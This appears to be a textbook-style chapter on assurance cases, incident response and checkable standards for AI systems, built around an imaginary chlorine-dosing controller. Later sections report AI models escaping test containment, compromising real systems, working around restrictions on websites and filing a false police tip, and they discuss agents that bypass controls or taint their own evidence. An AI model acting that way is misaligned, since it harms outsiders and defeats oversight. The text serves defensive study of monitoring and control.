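Raising the fixed dose to 3.5 mg/L would close the gap, but on an ordinary day it would leave a residual of 2.3 mg/L, above the plant's own limit of 2.0. The engineers could instead lower the envelope's limit on demand to 2.5 mg/L and have an operator set the dose in worse storms. This narrows the claim and takes some staff time. Whichever they choose, they should keep the challenge and their answer in the case. Otherwise a later engineer may raise the limit again without knowing why it was there.

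### From the model to the whole system

The subclaim about too little chlorine depends on a machine-learned model. The University of York's method for such components is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) begins from the safety requirements of the whole system and builds a safety case for the model in six stages:

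1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the model has to meet. At the waterworks, it must raise the dose when demand rises, while the separate cap prevents overdoses.
2. **Requirements.** They turn that role into requirements for performance and robustness. For example, the model might have to predict demand to within 0.3 mg/L in 99% of storm readings, even when the temperature sensor is one degree out.
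3. **Data management.** They specify what the data must cover, check that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keep some back for verification.
4. **Model learning.** They train the model, test it and record their design choices.
5. **Verification.** They test the model on data that its developers have not seen. At the waterworks, this means waiting for new storms.
6. **Deployment.** They install the model in the plant and check that it performs there as it did in the tests.

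Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument, and engineers may have to return to an earlier stage after a bad result. If the model underestimates demand during snowmelt, they may need more winter data or a different requirement. The full process produces 34 items of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to a component that detects pedestrians and triggers a car's emergency brakes, which gives a small organisation an example to copy.

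AMLAS covers models that learn offline from labelled examples, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). This excludes controllers that keep learning while they run the plant and those that learned by trial and error, such as the simulated delivery drone. AMLAS also would not have revealed the fallback's shortage of chlorine, because the fallback is outside the model.

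York's companion method, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), extends the argument to the complete system. Engineers start with the operating context and the hazardous situations that can arise in it, then argue that the design keeps the system safe, including when a part fails or conditions move outside the planned context. The AMLAS case becomes one branch of this argument. At the waterworks, engineers using SACE would have to consider what the fallback does at the edge of the envelope.

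UL 4600, a US standard written mainly for driverless vehicles, also requires a safety case for the whole product, including its maintenance and the people around it. The standard lists topics that the case must address and calls for an independent assessment. Under UL 4600, an argument is valid if evidence supports every claim and rests on objective data, as Herd and Heinemann (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. Like the NIST framework, the standard leaves safety thresholds to the organisation, but an assessor can dispute the chosen thresholds because the case states them.

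### Combining confidence

Suppose the engineers are 95% confident in each of the three subclaims for the chlorine controller, and the top claim is true only if all three are. If the subclaims are independent, their confidence in the top claim should be 0.95³, or about 86%. Without assuming independence, they can say only that it is between 85% and 95%. With 20 independent subclaims at 95% each, it would be about 36%. These figures also assume that the argument is sound. The argument in the original chlorine case was not, and more confidence in the drills could not have fixed it.

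Evidence for the same subclaim combines differently, because each new test can rule out some of the remaining ways to be wrong. Suppose the engineers think there is a 10% chance that the controller underdoses in severe storms. Simulated storms would expose this fault 80% of the time, and a good controller always passes. If the controller passes, the chance that it is faulty falls to

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) = 2.2%

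Passing a second, independent test of the same quality would reduce the chance of a fault from 2.2% to 0.4%. But the engineers' second test replays storms from the same three years of plant records they used to build the storm simulator. If those records contain no storm after a wildfire, neither test includes one. If a faulty controller that has passed the simulated storms therefore has a 90% chance of passing the replays too, the second pass lowers the chance of a fault only to 2.0%.

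The starting figure of 10% is a judgement. An engineer who began at 30% would still put the chance of a fault at 7.9% after the simulated storms. Calculations like these are better for comparing sources of evidence than for producing a final number. In this example, measuring residuals by hand for a few new storms would be much more useful than simulating another thousand.

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, found shared weaknesses in evidence about a software agent, using 456 recorded runs from a benchmark that simulates customer service for a telephone company. The benchmark's scoring program failed 231 runs, but it judged mainly whether the agent reached the expected outcome. It passed one run in which the agent read that the contract for a phone line had ended and restored the line anyway. Adding a program that checks the agent's actions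 against the company's rules raised the number of suspect runs to 391. A check on whether the agent's information supported its actions raised it to 401, and a monitor for early signs of failure raised it to 407.

The monitor and the scoring program both flagged 161 of the runs, compared with about 93 expected if they had been independent. Huang attributes the extra overlap to shared labels, and counts sources that share labels as one piece of evidence rather than as confirmation of each other. Huang also does not treat the 49 runs that no method flagged as evidence that the agent followed the rules, since all the methods may have missed the same violation.

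Huang sorts each obligation into one of three states: established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. At the waterworks, protection against overdoses might be established, while protection against underdosing in severe storms might be addressed but not established. A hazard analysis would also list loss of the town's water supply, which the case leaves unaddressed. A manager would probably find these labels more useful than a single confidence figure of 86%.

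### Updating the case during operation

The evidence in a case can go out of date, and UL 4600 introduced safety performance indicators to detect this. An indicator is a quantity measured in operation and compared with a threshold to check whether a particular claim in the case still holds. Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as accidents. Leading indicators give earlier warning. A leading indicator for the chlorine controller could be the number of hours each month in which demand differs from the model's prediction by more than 0.3 mg/L.

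Herd and Heinemann use indicators to adjust confidence in a claim while the system runs. Their method relies on Subjective Logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, adding up to 1. After r favourable and s unfavourable observations,

b = r ÷ (r + s + 2)  
d = s ÷ (r + s + 2)  
u = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

Uncertainty is 1 with no observations and shrinks as evidence of either kind accumulates. The method therefore distinguishes an untested claim from one with mixed results, whereas a single probability of 50% could describe either.

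Herd and Heinemann tried the method on software that helps a car recognise roadworks, focusing on the model that detects traffic cones. In tests before operation, the model found 2,334 of 2,440 cones (95.66%). The formulas turn this into a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then added some uncertainty because they could not be sure of the quality of the test data.

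Next they ran the car in a simulator. A camera frame counted as a violation if the model missed at least half of the nearby cones. After every ten frames, the method updated the claim in two steps:

- It added the ten results to the evidence for and against the claim.
- If there were any violations, it moved some of the remaining belief to disbelief as a penalty, in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator.

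The penalty makes confidence fall much faster than it rises. Without the added uncertainty, ten clean frames would raise belief in the claim from 0.9558 to 0.9560. With one violation in the ten, disbelief in the indicator is 1 ÷ 12. If the penalty moves exactly that share of belief, belief in the claim drops to about 0.876, whereas counting the bad frame as one more failure would have left it at 0.9555. Restoring the belief lost to the penalty would take about 440 clean windows, or 4,400 frames, without the added uncertainty, which speeds recovery by giving new evidence more weight.

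In the simulation, the model missed several cones, probably because some hid others. Belief in the claim fell and then recovered slowly. In a drive without violations, belief rose and uncertainty shrank. A short night drive left some uncertainty because it provided too little data. The experiment shows that the update rule behaves as intended, but Herd and Heinemann did not test whether the rule would prevent accidents.

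An indicator can support a claim only if its threshold is about as strict as the claim. A model that found only 60% of the cones in every frame would never trigger a violation, so belief in the claim would keep rising, even though the original claim rested on a rate of almost 96%.

The simulator also recorded where every cone was, but a car on a real road has no record of the cones it missed. Engineers would need a substitute, perhaps checking whether the model detects a cone only once the car is close to it. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent. At 20 frames a second, a window lasts only half a second, so a single hidden cone could spoil several in a row. A quiet stretch of road could supply thousands of clean frames with almost no new information. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge this assumption and plan to relax it.

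An operator still has to decide how to respond when confidence falls. Herd and Heinemann suggest increasing human oversight or retraining once disbelief passes a limit. To avoid unstable reactions, they also suggest waiting until a drop has lasted for a set time. That wait is reasonable for retraining, but when danger is immediate, a monitor and fallback have to respond without waiting for anyone to update the assurance case.

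### Linking the case to formal proofs

Engineers maintain most safety cases by hand, which is slow and prone to error. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) automate part of this work in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*. They link the safety argument to formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove or disprove that a system meets its specification. The tools they use check every state that a model of the system can reach.

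Abeywickrama and colleagues use the example of a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. The robot slows down if the dose rate passes one threshold, stops and waits to be retrieved if it passes a higher one, and ends the mission if its battery runs low. One verification tool checks rules such as the order of the patrol, and another, called PRISM, calculates the probabilities of different outcomes. The researchers wrote software that converts PRISM's results into part of the assurance case and regenerates that part whenever the results change. Engineers still have to link the other tool's results by hand.

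The plan also covers operation and later updates. A monitor would mark a claim as "reopened" when an assumption failed or confidence fell below a limit such as 0.95. After a software update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and use estimates of cost and importance to decide which evidence to renew first. Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far built only the design stage, so nobody knows how reliably the later stages would reopen the right claims.

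A proof also covers only the model that the tool examined. PRISM works from probabilities that engineers supply, so if the battery ages faster than they assumed, its answer will be wrong, however precise it is. A tool can prove that the robot always halts above the higher threshold, but people have to judge whether a highly radioactive spot is a good place to stop. If a new calculation lowers the chance of a successful mission from 99.9% to 97%, software can automatically update the number in the argument, but a person has to decide whether 97% is enough.

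### Objections to assurance cases

Critics have long argued that organisations write safety cases to justify decisions they have already taken. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's public inquiry reported in 2009 that the case had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. The people who prepared the case had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the work as paperwork.

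Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and concentrating them on the main risks. An organisation can also have someone with no stake in the launch look for defeaters before it sets a date. At the waterworks, that person could find the problem with the fallback by doing one subtraction. But the review works only if managers are willing to delay the launch when a challenge succeeds.

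Faulty reasoning is another problem. In 2006, William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues reported fallacies in several real safety arguments. A common one is to treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, such as concluding that water is dosed correctly because nobody has complained about it for three years. Another is to assume that a system is safe because each of its parts passed its tests. Reviewers can catch such errors in a written argument but not in a folder of results, though a long and well-presented case can also make a bad inference seem sound.

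There is also little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Britain began to require them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. It also gave the industry a new regulator at about the same time, so any later improvement cannot be credited to safety cases alone. Nancy Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook, has argued that trying to show that a system is safe encourages people to overlook signs that it is not. She would have engineers look for ways it could be unsafe instead. Engineers can combine the two approaches by using the constraints from a hazard analysis as the claims in the safety case. Because nobody has measured the effect of this work on accidents well, the main reason to require it is that it can expose errors.

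An AI system may produce some of the evidence used to assess it, a difficulty that older assurance cases rarely faced. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that finds a security flaw and writes a patch for a person to approve. Such agents can also write the tests and the summary that the reviewer reads. If the agent has misunderstood the flaw, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding, so the patch, tests and summary are not independent evidence. An attacker who can influence what the agent reads may be able to corrupt all three.

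One of Dykstra's design principles is to decouple evidence from the system. An organisation could do this by having a different team write the tests, or by keeping logs where the agent cannot alter them. The agent's own explanations can help a reviewer find a problem, but they should not be the only support for a claim. Dykstra also proposes testing how quickly a change invalidates old evidence. If a supplier updates the chlorine analyser on Monday and nobody marks the related claim as unsupported until Thursday, the plant has relied on an outdated case for three days.

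### OpenAI's steps towards safety cases

AI developers have begun to adopt the idea for their most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

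OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the safeguards the company uses from training to release. The company had tightened its requirements for training, testing and release after a research model escaped its isolation in July, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The review covers the model and its safeguards, and if the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

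The argument has to change at each stage because the context changes. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, since it does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm on its own. Once staff use the model, it is no longer inside the research sandbox and can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Proof that the sandbox is secure then gives little assurance, so the argument depends more on alignment, monitoring and software that blocks dangerous requests.

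Outside parties test OpenAI's most capable models before release, so some of the evidence comes from outside the company, but the decisions are still made internally. A safety advisory group within the company may examine them, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment of the safety case itself, which would better protect against the kind of assumption that undermined the Nimrod safety case.

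## Handling incidents, changes and the return to service

An incident can expose a mistake that every reviewer of the assurance case missed, and the operator has to respond quickly. The NIST framework places this response under its Manage function, which includes subcategories on shutdown (Manage 2.4) and recovery (Manage 2.3). Under Manage 4.3, the organisation tells relevant people, including affected communities, about incidents and errors, and documents how it tracked, handled and recovered from them. None of these subcategories mentions preserving evidence or specifies when a stopped system may restart.

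Ordinary cybersecurity procedures fill part of the gap. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) gives US civilian agencies a standard way to identify incidents, coordinate the response, recover and track the repairs. NIST's *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (2026), a draft for manufacturers, covers restoring industrial control systems. But an AI system can cause an incident without being attacked. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, lists user error, data drift and unauthorised decisions as unintentional kinds of AI incident. In the opinion piece *Thought for the week*, the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh (2026) writes that not many organisations have updated their response plans for AI, though he gives no figures.

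### From the alarm to the decision to resume

Suppose the AI controller at the imaginary waterworks raises the chlorine dose at 2:00 one morning for no obvious reason, and the fallback takes over. This contains the immediate danger, but staff still have to disconnect the controller from the pump so that it cannot regain control, and check whether any other equipment relies on the same faulty part. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to prepare a decision tree for containment that sets out what staff can isolate without stopping production, and the consequences of doing nothing.

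The controller should stay switched on for now, because a restart could erase its memory. Staff copy its logs, software version, settings and sensor readings to somewhere the controller cannot access. If people are still in danger, protecting them comes first, even if that destroys evidence. The plant also has to keep logs long enough for someone to notice the problem. The controller makes 288 decisions a day. If each record takes 2 kilobytes, two months of records fill about 35 megabytes, so a plant has little reason to overwrite them every week.

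Investigators then need to find out why the controller raised the dose and why the dose cap or the alarms did not stop it earlier. They can replay the recorded inputs offline to see whether the controller repeats the error. If they repair only the controller, the same weak controls will still be in place when the next fault occurs.

The plant can put the controller back in full service, give it narrower authority, return to an earlier version or retire it. Before the plant decides, residents may need advice about their water, and any other town running the same software may need to know about the problem. A first notice can therefore go out before anyone knows the cause, and the law may set a deadline for it.

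### The ten key practices of October 2026

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which gives guidance on incidents that begin with an AI agent's own behaviour. It defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the rules, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act that way. A near-miss is an event that carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one.

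For example, if the waterworks' ordering agent bypassed its permission rules and bought chlorine from an unapproved supplier, that would be a control incident. If the purchase failed only because the supplier's website was down, it would be a near-miss.

A cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a computer system or the information on it, whereas a control incident is defined by its source, the AI system. The two overlap when an agent breaks into another company's computers, but an agent can also cause a control incident by moving a valve, making a payment or contacting a stranger without authority. If an attacker hides instructions in an email and the agent obeys them, the agencies count the action as instructed, so they do not treat it as the main cause of a control incident. That distinction is useful for analysis, but staff will rarely know in the first hour whether an attacker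 was involved, so containment should be the same in both cases.

The agencies arrange the practices in five stages. The examples in the last column are not theirs.

| Stage | Key practices | Example for the ordering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Staff rehearse what to do if the agent uses an unapproved supplier |
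| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors | A manager plants a faulty order to see whether the alarm works |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Staff copy the logs, block new orders and revoke the agent's access |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume | An engineer repeats the forbidden purchase on a test copy and confirms that the new rule blocks it |
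| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly | The plant tells the supplier which orders were unauthorised |

Under the first practice, an organisation writes a policy that sets the response to defined scenarios and builds software to enforce it automatically. It also designs its security assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. Under the second, it defines warning signs and severity scores, runs drills and gives outsiders a way to report incidents. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, although they say that some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. Until there is a common scale, two companies could rate the same event differently, which would make their incident counts hard to compare.

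The practices are voluntary and are meant primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The trade-press summary *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) specifically mentions unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. In its announcement, NSA (2026) strongly encourages all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices.

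A waterworks could use much of this advice, including the drills and the limits on access. Other parts, such as preventing an agent from copying its own model, matter mainly to developers. The chlorine controller is not the kind of agent the agencies describe, so a wrong dose would probably not count as a control incident. The plant therefore needs a broader definition of a control incident, perhaps any event in which the controller leaves its operating envelope or a protective device fails to act.

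### Criticism on behalf of affected outsiders

An agent's mistake can harm people who have never dealt with its developer. In a 3 December opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed".

The agencies ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and to open a channel for reports. But a victim who relies on the developer may hear nothing until the developer notices the incident and chooses to disclose it, so victims also need their own plans. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks organisations whether their plans cover a supplier's internal test breaching their systems, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their customers.

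The responsibilities of developers, deployers and users in handling AI incidents are still unsettled. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying these responsibilities as work still to do, along with updating NIST's general guidelines on incident response. Meanwhile, a buyer can set some of these duties by contract, for instance by requiring the supplier to report an incident within 24 hours and keep the logs for a year.

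### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

When OpenAI paused its most advanced training in September, it already had a rule for when to stop. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the rule in August, after an earlier pause. Monitoring tools alert the company's safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation, even if they have not confirmed that the danger is real.

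OpenAI resumed work gradually after the August pause. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, many jobs stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to upgraded environments, and the company prioritized moving its safety and alignment work.

On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed. Beaumont's Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), quoted OpenAI as saying that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". During the pause, the company also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent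 in completing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI described its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published seven weeks after the pause ended. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

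The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order to stop. If the August time limits still apply, an hour could pass between detection and that order. An agent that makes a tool call every two seconds could make 1,800 calls in that hour and about 17 more before the system stops it. Halving the 30 minutes allowed for investigation would prevent 450 calls, far more than a faster stop could. A fast stop is still valuable, particularly after a kill switch has failed, but OpenAI would gain more by detecting and judging incidents sooner, or by blocking dangerous calls before they run.

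OpenAI's condition for resuming was much vaguer than its rule for stopping. An outsider can check whether a team paused a run within 30 minutes, but not whether managers were confident enough to resume on 1 October. A better condition would have named the test the new safeguards had to pass and who would judge the result.

### Anthropic's late discoveries

Anthropic's incidents show how long an unintended action can go unnoticed. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Kobie (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* that by September both Anthropic and OpenAI had admitted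 that their incidents went further than they had first reported.

Anthropic's search for similar cases eventually covered 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that all four cases occurred in tests built by the same partner and that Anthropic had notified everyone affected. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access.

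The faulty connection was an obvious cause, but investigators also tested whether the model misbehaved because it falsely believed it was in a simulation. They edited one transcript to make it clearer that it was not. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 then acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Fixing the connection would therefore have removed only part of the problem. Anthropic judged that the models' misbehaviour was narrow in scope and unlikely in ordinary use. It was assessing its own product, but it published the transcript so that others could examine it.

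Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new control for its test environments. When a classifier detects a model aggressively probing or trying to escape its environment, or unexpectedly obtaining internet access, the control blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

On 9 October Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension was sensible because the same weakness could have done more harm on another website.

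In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A channel for outside reports would have helped only if the police had known that the tip came from Anthropic's software. Agents could identify themselves and their operator when they contact a website, which would give the recipient somebody to call. More frequent searches would also help. If a company searches its logs every 90 days, an average of 45 days passes between an incident and the next search. Searching weekly reduces this to three and a half days, although a search at either interval can miss the incident.

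### Changes that call for new validation

A repair is also a change, and it can introduce a new fault. Before approving any change, engineers can use the assurance case to find the claims that depend on the altered part, then repeat the tests behind those claims. Five kinds of change deserve attention:

- **The model.** A new version may behave differently in any situation, so most of the earlier performance tests need repeating. The operator should ask the supplier to keep the version fixed until those tests are complete.
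- **The prompt.** Suppose a manager instructs the ordering agent to keep two weeks' supply of chlorine, or 672 kilograms. The agent may order up to 500 kilograms without approval, so it might now split a delivery into two orders. The gate that forbids a second open order needs a new test, even though nobody changed it.
- **The tools.** If the supplier adds a "repeat monthly" option to its ordering page, a rule that checks only the quantity will let a standing order through.
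- **The sensors.** A replacement chlorine analyser might average its readings over three minutes. This could lengthen the handover to the fallback from 10 minutes to 13. If the residual can rise by 0.1 mg/L a minute, the handover has to begin at 2.7 mg/L, where 3.0 was low enough before.
- **The surroundings.** A wildfire upstream can change the river water without anyone touching the controller. No engineer will file a change request for a wildfire, so the plant has to rely on its monitors and safety performance indicators to show that old evidence may no longer apply.

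If an emergency repair has to go into service before all the tests are complete, the operator can restrict the system's authority until they are.

### Staged release and rollback

A staged release limits the harm from faults that the tests missed. The new version first runs in shadow mode, in which it receives live data and proposes actions but controls nothing. Engineers compare its proposals with the current system's actions. Shadow mode cannot reveal every fault, because the new version's proposals do not affect the data it receives next. The next stage therefore gives it real control at a few sites or over a narrow range.

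Suppose a company updates the controllers at 200 pumping stations, and the new version has a fault that appears on average once in every 100 days at each station. A release to all 200 would produce about 28 faults in two weeks. If the company starts with ten stations, they provide 140 station-days in the same period, with an expected 1.4 faults. The chance of seeing at least one is

1 − 0.99^140 ≈ 76%

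A fault ten times rarer would have only a 13% chance of appearing in this trial. The company could extend the trial, but it would probably learn more by choosing ten stations that include the most difficult conditions than by spending another two weeks at easy sites.

Rollback means returning to the previous version when the new one performs badly. Staff need a complete copy of the old version, including its prompt, settings and permissions, and they should practise restoring it. The old version must also work with the current equipment. If the waterworks installed a new analyser together with the new controller, the old software may misinterpret the analyser's readings. If the operator rents the model, the supplier may have withdrawn the earlier one. If the problem comes from the river, the old controller may fail too, so the plant still needs its fallback.

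### Setting the conditions for return in advance

After an incident, each day out of service costs money, so managers may accept weaker evidence than they would have before. An organisation can reduce this pressure by writing down the conditions for return to service before an incident occurs. These conditions should specify the tests, the observation period and the person who decides, preferably someone who is not responsible for the system's output.

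Suppose the chlorine controller had made the same error about once every ten days. If a repair had no effect, the chance of 30 days without the error would be exp(−30/10), or 5%. The plant could therefore require 30 such days in shadow mode, then a period of limited control. Running the fallback for those 30 days would use an extra 720 kilograms of chlorine, equal to 15 days' normal supply. Many plants could afford the extra chlorine, but the fallback works only if demand stays low enough. An operator with an expensive fallback will be under more pressure to return the system to service early.

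The following table gives conditions that an operator could adapt.

| What happened | First action | Condition for normal service |
|---|---|---|
| A control worked and staff know the cause | Stay on the fallback and save the logs | The repaired system passes the case that triggered the control |
| A control worked but nobody knows the cause | Stay on the fallback and replay the records | Engineers reproduce the fault and show that the repair removes it |
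| A control failed | Stop every system that relies on it | The control passes a drill, and staff have searched old logs for similar failures |
| The system affected outsiders | Contain it and notify them | Staff have identified everyone affected and tested the new containment |
| Staff plan a change | Keep the present version running | The new version passes the affected tests and a staged release |
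| Staff discover an unplanned change | Restrict the system or roll it back | The changed system passes the tests required for a planned change |

When investigators cannot reproduce a rare fault, waiting to see whether it recurs is of little use. For an error that appears once a year, the calculation above would require three years without a recurrence. The operator can still return the system to service if its authority is limited so that the same error could do no serious harm. If the task cannot be done with such limited authority, people or a simpler controller should keep doing it.

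## Writing and choosing standards that can be checked

An operator's own conditions for returning a system to service bind only that operator. A customer, insurer or regulator who wants every operator to meet the same conditions needs a standard or a law, and a way to check who complies.

### What compliance shows

An organisation that follows an outcome framework such as NIST's can show that it has considered its risks and recorded what it did about them. It judges its own success, and no outside body certifies the result.

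A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, as the first certifiable management-system standard for AI. The standard has 38 controls under nine objectives. An accredited body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, which typically lasts three years with an audit each year.

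The certificate is good evidence about procedures but much weaker evidence about any one system. The chlorine controller at the imaginary waterworks makes 105,120 decisions a year. If one in a thousand is wrong and an auditor reads 100 decisions, the auditor has about a 10% chance of finding at least one bad one (1 − 0.999^100).

Technical standards deal with the system itself. ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) covers controllability, the ability of a person or another machine to intervene in what an AI system is doing. It includes how to observe the system's state, how to hand over control, what resources the handover takes, and how to verify it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. It deals with AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional equipment that guards an AI-controlled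 machine, as the dose cap does at the waterworks. It also sorts AI technology by whether engineers can apply existing safety standards, such as IEC 61508, directly, only with extra methods, or not at all.

"TR" stands for technical report, a type of ISO document that contains no requirements. A supplier who claims to comply with TR 5469 has therefore told the buyer very little. ISO and IEC plan to include requirements in a successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

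Before selling a high-risk AI system in the European Union, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including water supply, the provider carries out this check itself.

| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC TS 8200 and TR 5469 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
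| Monitoring | Track the system's behaviour in production | Decide what to measure and when, then review the results | Make the system's state observable and detect faults | Keep logs and analyse performance throughout the system's life |
| Human control | Define oversight roles; be able to override and deactivate | Assign responsibilities and set procedures for use | Plan and verify the transfer of control | Let a person understand, override and stop the system |
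| Evidence | The organisation's own records | Certificate, audit records and a list of the controls that apply | Tests and engineering analysis | Technical documentation, logs and a declaration of conformity |
| Who checks | The organisation | An accredited certification body | The maker, the buyer or an assessor they hire | The provider or an outside body, then public authorities |

### The parts of a checkable clause

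Vague sentences occur in all of these documents. Take the clause "Operators shall be able to intervene in a timely manner". An inspector who watched an operator take eight minutes could not say whether the plant had met it. To be checkable, the clause needs six parts:

| Part | Question | Answer for the chlorine controller |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what must do it? | The operator on duty |
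| Condition | When does the clause apply? | When the AI controller is setting the dose and the flow is at least 1,000 m³ an hour |
| Measure | What does the inspector measure? | Time from a high-chlorine alarm to manual control of the pump |
| Threshold | Which results pass? | Five minutes or less |
| Test method | How does the inspector measure it? | A simulated alarm, without warning, at a random time each week |
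| Record | What can somebody check later? | The time taken, the operator, the flow and the software version |

The threshold comes from the plant's figures. In the worst case, the automatic switch to the fallback happens ten minutes after the alarm. Corrected water takes five minutes to reach the analyser, so the operator has five minutes to act. At half the flow, the water takes the full ten minutes and the operator has no time, so the condition includes a minimum flow.

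The rewritten clause reads:

> Whenever the AI controller is setting the dose and the flow is at least 1,000 cubic metres an hour, the operator on duty must be able to switch the pump to manual control within five minutes of a high-chlorine alarm. Once a week, at a random time when these conditions hold, a supervisor triggers a simulated alarm without warning. The plant records the time taken, the operator, the flow and the software version, and keeps the records for three years.

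The frequency of the test matters too. If the plant ran monthly drills and passed all 12 in a year, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Passing 52 weekly drills lowers that limit to 5.6%. At ten minutes each, the weekly drills take less than nine hours a year.

A checkable clause can still be the wrong one. For example, an operator could take control in four minutes and then set a bad dose, so the plant also needs a clause on the doses operators set.

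### Prescribing a mechanism or a result

The writers of a standard also have to choose whether to prescribe a mechanism or a result. To prevent overdoses, for example, they might require a device, separate from the AI, that caps the dose at 3.5 mg/L, or require the residual to stay below 4.0 mg/L.

An inspector can test the device in a morning, whereas showing from experience alone that overdoses happen less than once a century would take about 300 years of operation without an overdose. Prescribing a mechanism therefore suits rare, severe harms, and lets someone check the protection before anyone is hurt.

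An operator can install a required mechanism and gain little protection from it. Two analysers on the same sample line would satisfy a clause requiring two analysers, but a blocked line would disable both. A required mechanism can also become outdated or rule out a better design, a particular problem for AI because the technology changes so quickly. If a standard requires a result instead, engineers are free to improve the design, provided that somebody can measure the result in time.

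US drinking water law uses both approaches. It sets a maximum level for a contaminant if measuring it is feasible, and otherwise requires a treatment technique. Plants cannot practically count every *Giardia* parasite and virus in the water they supply, so they rely on filter performance, chlorine concentration and contact time to show that they have removed or inactivated enough of them.

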